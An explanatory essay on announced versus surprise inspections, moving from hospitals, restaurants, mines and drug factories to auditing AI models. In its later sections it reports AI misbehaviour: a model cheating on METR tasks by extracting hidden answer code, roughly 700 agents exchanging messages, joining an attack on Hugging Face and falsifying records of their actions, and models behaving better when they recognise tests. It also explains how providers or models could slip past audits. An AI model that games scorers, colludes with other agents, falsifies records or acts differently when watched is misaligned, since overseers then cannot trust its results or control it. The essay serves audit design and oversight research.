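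The same correction would give a margin of about five points either way instead of two, but the reported confidence interval is narrower than that and excludes a five-point difference. This may be partly because the analysis allowed for some indicators being harder to meet than others. But the published interval may be too narrow, because the analysis estimated the margin by repeatedly resampling the hospitals, and 22 of the 100 attempts failed to produce an answer.

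### Why the Danish result differs from the others

The Danish researchers had agreed that results would stay private and wouldn't affect accreditation, so hospitals in the announced group had little reason to prepare. In the model, a firm pays r to tidy up only if r is less than the fine, and here the equivalent of the fine was close to zero. Ehlers and colleagues raise this possibility and add that managers who resented the whole system may have decided to do nothing. They couldn't confirm rumours that hospitals had done this, and they point out that politicians took a strong interest in survey results. They had predicted in their protocol that the trial would underestimate the effect of surprise if the announced group didn't prepare.

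The restaurants in Las Vegas, by contrast, risked a lower grade. Zou's study includes a close parallel to the Danish trial. More than 800 American sites measure other hazardous pollutants that have no legal limit, mostly on the same one-day-in-six schedule. Zou found no gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days around those sites.

The unannounced group may also have been better prepared than it would be under a real system of surprise visits. These hospitals expected surveyors in about three months, and some may already have started preparing. If so, the trial compared hospitals at two stages of preparation.

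The Danish hospitals had so few failures that even a large relative effect would be small in absolute terms. If surprise had raised the share of failures by 31 per cent, as it did for critical violations in Las Vegas, the share would have risen from 3.5 to 4.6 per cent. That 1.1-point difference is well inside the trial's confidence interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Another possible explanation is that Danish hospitals don't try to look better than usual for surveyors. They are mostly public, have little to fear from a survey, and already publish a lot of data about their performance. The trial doesn't show whether this or the lack of consequences explains the result. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign hospitals to announced or unannounced surveys whose results have consequences.

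The trial also didn't test whether surprise makes hospitals behave better all year, because all 23 hospitals believed they knew the date and so had no reason to stay ready at all times. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for a new Australian study, notes that the Danish researchers didn't examine how an unannounced system affects hospitals' safety culture. After its own trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals.

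### How firms find out

Inspections that are officially unannounced can still be expected. Before 2000, the Joint Commission gave American hospitals advance warning of some surveys that it described as unannounced. It made unannounced visits its normal practice in 2006, but they come 18 to 36 months after the previous one, so hospitals know when to expect them. Staff receive a message every few years that their hospital "is in the survey window", according to the Society of Hospital Medicine.

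Suppose that neglecting a rule saves a hospital 1 unit of money a month and that the penalty for being caught is 30 units. If surveys came completely at random, once every 27 months on average, the expected penalty would be about 1.1 units a month, so the hospital would always obey. If it knows that nobody will come for 17 months after a survey, it can neglect the rule for those months and obey only until the next survey, which means neglecting it nearly two-thirds of the time. A regulator can prevent this by sending inspectors back to a few hospitals soon after a visit, so that no hospital can be sure it won't be inspected.

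Firms can also learn which inspector is likely to come. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than those who had inspected it before. This was partly because restaurants had learnt what their usual inspector cared about and concentrated on that, and partly because inspectors paid closer attention on their first visit. Rotating inspectors would help with both problems at little cost.

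Someone may also warn the firm. Let t be the chance that a warning arrives early enough for the firm to tidy up. The breach then costs it

p[(1 − t)F + tr]

a month on average. With the numbers used at the start, this is 2 − 1.8t, so inspections stop deterring the breach once warnings come more than about 56 per cent of the time. Each warning saves the firm 18, the difference between the fine and the cost of tidying up, so it has good reason to organise them.

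Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia had a system for warning miners that an inspector had arrived, although federal law has banned advance notice of mine inspections since 1977. Bobbie Pauley, who worked there as a miner and dispatcher in 2008 and 2009, testified that a guard called her as soon as an inspector arrived on the property. She then paged the miners underground, who would make sure they were "running legal", according to Insurance Journal (2015). Price reports in *UBB blast investigations result in arrest* that the guards also gave warnings on a separate radio channel that staff in the mine office could hear. While the inspector travelled from the gate to the coal face, the miners could fix any problems that took little time.

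An explosion at the mine in April 2010 killed 29 people. Some workers later testified that managers had found ways to warn them of inspections, while Massey officials denied giving any illegal warnings, CBS News reported. The penalty for a tip-off was small, a $1,000 fine and six months in jail according to Mining Monthly. The mine's security chief, Hughie Elbert Stover, was sentenced to 36 months, but for making a false statement and obstructing the investigation, according to ISHN's *Mining exec charged for giving heads up on MSHA inspections*.

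The practice continued even after that disaster. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration reports that it caught operators warning miners underground in two of the surprise inspections it carried out in the following months (MSHA 2010). The US Department of Labor's *MSHA* describes several recent cases, including one in 2012 in which a truck driver reportedly used citizens' band radio to tell another West Virginia mine that inspectors were on their way. Inspectors can make warnings less useful by arriving in a group and going straight to different parts of the site. Makofske suggests the same for Las Vegas, where several inspectors could start in different restaurants of a casino at once without working more hours in total.

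### Surprise visits to foreign drug factories

In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories. Most of its surprise inspections had been at American factories, while foreign ones had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Twelve weeks is long enough to clean a factory, train staff for interviews and rewrite records. The FDA said the change was meant to hold foreign companies to the same oversight as domestic ones.

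The FDA's main evidence was that its inspectors find deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign factories have had time to prepare. Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reports this comparison, along with the agency's yearly totals of about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections. The higher rate suggests that foreign factories deserve more attention, but it is weak evidence that unannounced inspections would find more, because announced inspections already catch these deficiencies. The FDA may also choose foreign factories that it has reason to worry about, which would raise the rate whatever the notice period.

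An FDA pilot programme could provide better evidence. The agency began unannounced visits in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 it had carried out 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). These figures don't cover what inspectors found. Comparing findings from announced and unannounced visits would show the effect of surprise only if the FDA had chosen at random which factories got notice. If it chose factories it already suspected for unannounced visits, those visits would find more problems even if notice made no difference.

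### Preparation, cooperation and the right to enter

Firms put a lot of work into preparing for announced inspections, and some of it is wasted if they stop when the inspectors leave. Unannounced inspections shift that effort towards being ready all the time. They can also waste the inspectors' time, because the manager may be away or the records locked up. Simonsen and colleagues worried that surprised hospitals wouldn't be able to find documents or guides for the surveyors, but the surveyors reported no shortage of time, data or staff. Ehlers and colleagues describe the hospitals' reactions as positive, though these surveys had no consequences, which made them easier to welcome than ones that could close a department.

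Surprise may also make firms less cooperative. An inspector who arranges a visit can make sure that the manager is there, go through the kitchen with him and explain what to change. This approach encourages operators to look for hazards themselves before anyone falls ill. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2007) describes a version in Los Angeles County that combined inspections requested by owners with unannounced ones and public grades. That seems sensible, since an owner can ask for advice without risking his grade, which still depends on an unannounced inspection.

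US law also limits surprise inspections. An inspector generally needs the owner's consent or a warrant to enter the non-public areas of a business. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm had turned away a workplace safety inspector, and the Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant. An inspector can get one without evidence of a breach by showing that her agency selected the firm under a neutral general plan, and a judge can issue it without telling the firm. But unless she brings the warrant on her first visit, an owner who refuses her entry has advance notice of the inspection while she goes to court.

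The Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, whose owners know that inspectors will come. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it allowed federal mine inspections without a warrant, partly because operators warned in advance could easily hide safety hazards. The exception is narrow, and in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court refused to extend it to hotels. It held that hotel owners must have a chance to ask a neutral official to review a police demand for guest records before they can be punished for refusing it.

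Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* (2025) notes that neither the main federal law on food and drugs nor the FDA's own regulations require it to give foreign manufacturers notice. But American warrants don't apply abroad, so inspectors can't force their way into a foreign factory, and they may need a visa to visit one. The FDA can block imports from a factory that turns its inspectors away, but this is a serious threat only to a company that needs American customers. The agency also needs enough inspectors to make the trips, and anonymous officials said recent staff cuts had already made it harder to keep up, according to Daily Intake.

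## Whether surprise helps when a model has been trained to pass

An unannounced inspection can catch a dirty floor because floors soon get dirty again after cleaning. But the effects of training stay in a model's weights, so they are present whether or not the inspection is announced.

A model with weights w gives output y to input x with probability P(y | x, w), which doesn't depend separately on the date. Apart from chance, an unannounced audit can therefore give a different result from an announced one only if the provider would have used the notice to change w or something in x, such as the standing instructions it adds to each request.

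A good result can mislead an auditor in three situations. The provider may give her a different model from the one its customers use, it may have trained the model to do well in the audit, or the model may respond differently to anything that looks like a test, perhaps without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10 per cent of its medical conversations with customers, but in only 1 per cent of those in an announced audit. The table shows roughly what the auditor would find if she changed one thing about the audit.

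| Why the announced audit found only 1% | Surprise date | Unseen questions of the same kind | Requests that look like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor gets a different model | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| The provider trained the model towards the audit | 1% | Between 1% and 10% | 10% |
| The model recognises tests | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The last column assumes a perfect disguise, which is hard to achieve.

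### A different model for the auditor

A provider can send requests from the auditor's account to a cautious model and all other requests to the model its customers use. Once set up, this works on any day and for any question, because the cautious model answers new questions as cautiously as old ones. Surprise helps only if the provider must do some work before each audit, such as replacing the model on the machines the auditor will use. To get around a permanent setup, the auditor has to send questions through an ordinary customer's account and make them look like a customer's.

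She could also demand proof that the two models are the same. A provider can compute a digest of a model's numbers, as it does for the stored answers in Godinot and colleagues' protocol, and changing even one number would change the digest. Secure hardware can then certify which model produced an answer, as in the *Attestable Audits* prototype. If every answer to a customer came with such a certificate, she could collect 300 at random and have a 95 per cent chance of finding a substitution that affected 1 per cent of requests, since 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.95.

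Outside testers often work without any such proof. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an online connection that OpenAI provided. METR (2026) lists two versions, the final one and another described as "railfree", presumably with fewer safeguards. METR could read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, but a tester with this kind of access can't check which model produced them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI substituted another model.

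A matching digest would cover only those numbers. The company can add instructions, filter the answers or connect the model to tools, and any of these can change what customers get. The certificate would have to cover them too, and the regulator would have to decide which updates require a new audit. A match with the public product also doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally. If the company submits and sells the same model, the digests will match even if it trained that model to pass the audit.

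### Training towards the audit

A surprise date can't expose test-specific training, because that training is already complete when the auditor arrives. Keeping the subject of an audit secret can still be useful, because a provider that learns in March that the regulator will test medical advice in April has time to train the model on medical questions.

Unseen questions help less if the training also improves the model's answers to them. Suppose a provider trains a model on 1,000 typical audit questions, and its share of acceptable answers to them rises from 60 to 95 per cent. The model now scores 85 per cent on new questions of the same kind, but only 62 per cent in ordinary conversations. An auditor who compares the old questions with the new ones will find a gap of 10 points and may conclude that the model has memorised some answers. But the gap between the old questions and ordinary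 conversations is 33 points, so the auditor has found less than a third of it. Koretz and colleagues had the same problem in the school district they studied, where pupils did as well on a parallel form of the test as on the official one.

A provider can unintentionally train a model to pass tests rather than to behave well. When it catches the model misbehaving in use, it will often turn the incident into a new test and adjust the model until the model passes. Each adjustment is reasonable, but it corrects only faults the provider can see. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, points out that this process may favour models that misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice.

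### Models that look for the scorer

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This rewards anything the scorer accepts, including tricks that its designers overlooked. A model that has learnt to look for such tricks may use them in an audit too, even if the provider has never seen the audit questions.

METR came across this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model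 METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. The lowest may well be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the highest includes credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the cheating doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the general trend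 and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

A much more serious case came the following month, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software, on a large number of agents (copies of AI models that work through a task on their own). Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done.

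They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for information about the scorer. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to satisfy.

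Lazear expected higher penalties to make people work harder at finding out what an examiner will check, and these agents did much the same. Keeping the scoring private didn't stop them from gaming it, and gave them something to investigate. An auditor can remove one cause of gaming by setting only tasks that can be done, though GPT-5.6 Sol's record in June suggests that this wouldn't be enough. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones traced back to the conditions of training and use.

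### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. The model needn't have seen the questions before, since it may notice the tidy wording of an exam question or a scenario in which misbehaving is suspiciously easy. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the request is probably a test.

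In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Schoen and colleagues measured how often this happened. They compared an early and a late version of a model from one stretch of the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's o3. This stretch was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. They gave both versions alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend when it has an opportunity not to. The written reasoning mentioned such a test in 2 per cent of the early version's attempts and 20.6 per cent of the late version's.

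The training had included no alignment tests, so the model can't just have learnt to recognise those particular ones. In tests of ability, the share that mentioned alignment tests stayed at zero, so the model hadn't started to mention them everywhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya then counted any reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, and this increased in both kinds of test. In one test it became more common even though the reasoning as a whole didn't get longer. In another, the instructions said that the model was being tested and that a high score would block its release. Its reasoning about the test increased during training, but not in a version where a low score would block the release.

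A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so some researchers ask it directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed these to 12 models, asked up to five questions about whether each record came from a test, and averaged the answers into a score. They then calculated the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model may not consider the question unless asked. The real conversations came from public collections,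 which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Companies publish a report called a system card with each major model, and several cards from 2026 discuss evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, Anthropic describes the model's evaluation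 awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

A falling rate of such remarks is therefore hard to interpret. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal computation. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of that card with the same title as O'Brien's report, gives the results by conversational turn. Anthropic found clear internal signs without a remark in 6.5 per cent of turns, a remark without clear internal signs in 0.8 per cent, and both in 0.3 per cent. Reading the reasoning therefore missed more than 95 per cent of the turns with clear internal signs, while the internal method missed nearly three-quarters of the turns with a remark.

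### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless does no harm to an audit. Let a be the share of test requests that a model takes for a test, and b the share of real requests that it mistakes for one. Let u be its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, and s its rate when it does. If suspicion is the only difference between the audit and ordinary use, the audit will understate the model's misbehaviour by

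(a − b)(u − s).

With a = 0.8, b = 0.1, u = 10 per cent and s = 1 per cent, the audit finds misbehaviour in 2.8 per cent of cases and customers encounter it in 9.1 per cent. Li and colleagues' experiment concerns the first bracket. If u and s are equal, the second bracket is zero and the audit is accurate no matter how well the model recognises tests. The difference could also be negative. A model might behave worse in a test because nothing it does has real consequences, and the audit would then overstate the danger.

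The best evidence that a model's recognition of a test affects its behaviour comes from experiments that change that recognition. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about Apollo's work, describes two from its joint study with OpenAI. Hidden misbehaviour became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning and let it continue, and less common when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts a similar experiment in which Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its internal computation. The model became more likely to misbehave in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it.

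Other studies found small or inconsistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed similar remarks in reasoning models that anyone can download, and found at most small effects on the answers. It also notes that in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiments, the effect of test awareness on safety varied in size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that a model's ability to detect a test can diverge substantially from any change in its behaviour. Even in the o3 training run, the misbehaviour rate in one test ended close to where it started, although the model's reasoning about oversight had increased.

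These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the test. The effect seems fairly well established for some leading models and doubtful for many open ones, and nobody has measured it well enough to correct an audit result for it. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of that training run and o3's release, while reasoning about scoring and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learnt to behave well for good reasons or only to leave such reasoning out of what it writes.

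*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) had already proposed putting the burden on developers, who would have to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests, such as that a model hasn't deliberately underperformed, and justify them to independent experts. If they couldn't, they would have to stop development. This remedy is severe because Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, but a regulator could require developers to state their assumptions without imposing the automatic halt.

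### Questions taken from real conversations

Making a test look real is harder than removing the obvious clues. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that small models recognise tests mostly by their format, while somewhat larger ones rely more on the context. Rewriting a multiple-choice question as a casual message may therefore fool a small model but not a larger one. Hobbhahn says that models also hold false beliefs about the world, so accurate details can look fake to them. His team once had to rewrite a test because an OpenAI model kept rejecting, in its reasoning, the idea that its successor could be called anything but GPT-5.

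An auditor can build tests from real conversations instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model judged that it was being tested about as often as it did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

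The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, all with users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at how the released model had behaved. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7. Most of the rates the method predicted were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

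On average, the new method did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. Its largest error concerned a trick called calculator hacking, which occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies rather than the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues, who work for the company whose models they were testing, blame differences between the simulation and the real service, which they think they can reduce.

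This method largely removes the incentive to game the test. If the questions are a fair sample of what customers ask, training the model to handle them well also makes it better for customers, and the regulator can publish the method without losing anything. But the provider holds the conversations, so the auditor would need to draw the sample herself or watch the provider draw it to make sure it is fair. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, gives weaker but still useful predictions. An outside auditor can use it without anyone's permission, though a provider can also train on it.

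Replaying real conversations is also a poor way to find rare but disastrous behaviour. If a model gives usable help with a weapon once in a million conversations, an auditor needs to replay about three million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. So she still needs questions designed to provoke the worst behaviour, and a model can often recognise those as tests.

### Comparing versions and inspecting the training

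Companies save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. An auditor who gives each checkpoint the same test can see when a behaviour appeared. The joint study found the rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent this way, and Heidari and colleagues used the same method on Olmo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints. In the larger of the two models they tested, 0.9 per cent of answers contained some sign of evaluation awareness after the initial training on text. This rose to 3.4 per cent after training on example answers, and to 6.1 per cent in the final version.

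To find test-specific training, the auditor would look for a stage at which the audit score jumped while the score on replayed conversations hardly moved, then examine what the provider had done at that stage. But a comparison only shows what has changed. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on similar models, with no critical changes in its design or training incentives. If the older models had passed their tests only by recognising them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have inherited the fault, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

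The auditor can search the training data for audit questions, close copies of them, or a large number of exercises in the audit's style. The reward settings show what behaviour earned the model a higher score. It is especially important to know whether the company penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that such training may only make a model better at avoiding detection, and METR credits OpenAI for not doing it. An auditor who knew this setting could better judge whether a fall in the model's remarks about tests is a good sign.

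Clean training records don't prove that a model lacks evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn reports that before one short training run, Apollo and OpenAI removed every example in which the reasoning mentioned a test, but the model's evaluation awareness still increased. Claude Opus 4.5 had about as much evaluation awareness as Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had trained them differently. The records are therefore more useful for showing that a provider trained a model to pass the audit than for ruling out evaluation awareness in a model that nobody trained to recognise tests. Few outsiders see these records. O'Brien reports that independent evaluators lack the time and access to test leading models rigorously, and wants access standards that would cover information about training data.

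### Looking inside the model

While a model processes a request, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for a pattern that distinguishes tests from real use. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, with one of each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations:

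v = (1/16) × Σ (a<sub>user</sub> − a<sub>evaluator</sub>).

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To classify a new request, they measured how far its activations pointed along v, with a low value suggesting a test. At the best stage of the computation, this method separated tests from ordinary conversations better than chance in all six open models they studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale as Li and colleagues' results. But it hardly predicted which requests would lead a model to mention a test. The tests and ordinary conversations also differed in subject and style, so the method may partly be detecting those differences.

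Researchers can also steer a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of v while it runs. An auditor could use steering to suppress evaluation awareness during a test and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to write code differently when it recognised a test. With steering, the model behaved in the test as it did with real users. This is good evidence that the method can work, because the researchers knew how the model would behave when it did not recognise a test.

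When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean that the model would behave worse with real customers than in tests. Anthropic suggests that checking whether a request is a test may instead be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, in which case suppressing it would disable a safeguard that also works in ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tries to separate evaluation awareness from refusal by altering individual units of the model. Strong steering can also damage a model's general performance, and in Heidari and colleagues' experiments one model sometimes returned nothing.

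All this requires access to the model's activations, which testers who can only send questions don't have. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need this access because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests done without it. METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's cheating fairly reassuring, because the cheating was open enough for OpenAI and METR to notice, which suggests they would have noticed something worse. If a later model shows far fewer faults, METR will be more worried, since the model may have learnt to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't rule this out before a release without deep access to the company's internal systems.

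## Surprise visits and permanent evaluators inside AI companies

An auditor who questions a model through an online connection can't see how the company trained it, which version customers get or what the company's own staff let it do. To learn this, she needs access to the company's computers and employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model with unintended goals might do serious harm inside a company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. Apollo adds that the Hugging Face attack happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to have caught it.

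### What an inspector could find, and what notice would change

Unlike a model's training, much of this evidence can change quickly once people know that inspectors are coming.

| Evidence | What it can show | What a company could do with a day's notice | What is harder to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Whether training rewarded passing tests | Delete or withhold files | Saved checkpoints, which must match the records |
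| Deployed versions | Whether customers get the model the auditor tested | Switch customers to a safer version | Answers that customers have already saved |
| Internal use | What the company lets its own agents do | Suspend a risky project | Logs of what the agents did earlier |
| Incident logs | How often models misbehaved and how staff responded | Delete or reclassify entries | Messages and outside reports about the same incident |
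| Staff accounts | Shortcuts and worries that nobody wrote down | Coach people or send them home | Accounts from people who have left |

Surprise visits are most useful for checking deployed versions and internal use, because engineers can change both in minutes and change them back after the visit. Surprise matters less for training records, which are hard to forge. An inspector can take a saved checkpoint, repeat the next few steps of training with the recorded data and settings, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because computers don't always add numbers in the same order, but an invented record should produce a large difference.

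Deleting a record is much quicker than forging one. If a company has to send the regulator a digest of each day's logs, the regulator can detect any later deletion. This doesn't help if staff never logged the incident, so inspectors also need to compare the log with other sources. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. OpenAI's internal records should show whether that number is right, and because the company is being sued, it has a legal duty to preserve them.

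Employees can also tell an inspector where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says they "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). A company can prepare its staff for expected questions within a few days, but not easily for questions about something the inspector found that morning.

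### Powers of entry in Europe and America

In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities check whether products on sale follow the rules. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets them inspect sites without notice, enter business premises and obtain samples under a cover identity. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends these powers to AI systems and lets authorities use some of them remotely. An official could therefore open an account under another name to see how a system treats ordinary customers. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of such systems, including some hiring software, will also have to give authorities full access to their documentation and training data. Officials can demand the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient.

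General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. But each request must give reasons and set a deadline, so the provider always gets notice. Neither article lets the Commission enter a provider's premises. This omission was probably deliberate, because the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms.

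Article 75, as adopted in 2024, may offer a way round this. When a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product, including unannounced inspections. The office might then find evidence about the model while inspecting the product. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a general-purpose model, by up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But European officials have no right to enter an office in San Francisco, just as American drug inspectors have no right to enter a factory in India.

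Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which gives companies months to prepare for each one. The auditor will therefore learn more from evidence that accumulates all year, such as logs, than from what she sees on the day. She could also vary the date of the audit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, is voluntary. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reprinted in Formosa Deportiva. A company could do that by hiring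 any outside firm to check almost anything.

### From a short audit to continuous checking

An auditor can spend a week reading what a company gives her or years checking it independently, and the public should know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
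|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice, proposed as the starting point for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
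| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues list the inside of the model, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff and the allocation of computing power. Checking how computing power is allocated is useful against deception because training a large model takes an enormous amount of it. If a company's machines did 100 units of work last month and the projects it disclosed account for only 80, the auditor can ask what used the other 20.

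Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as safety culture, conduct a new review after a release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the public service for changes in behaviour. The software would catch a company that swaps in a different model for an afternoon, provided the company can't tell monitoring requests from customers' requests.

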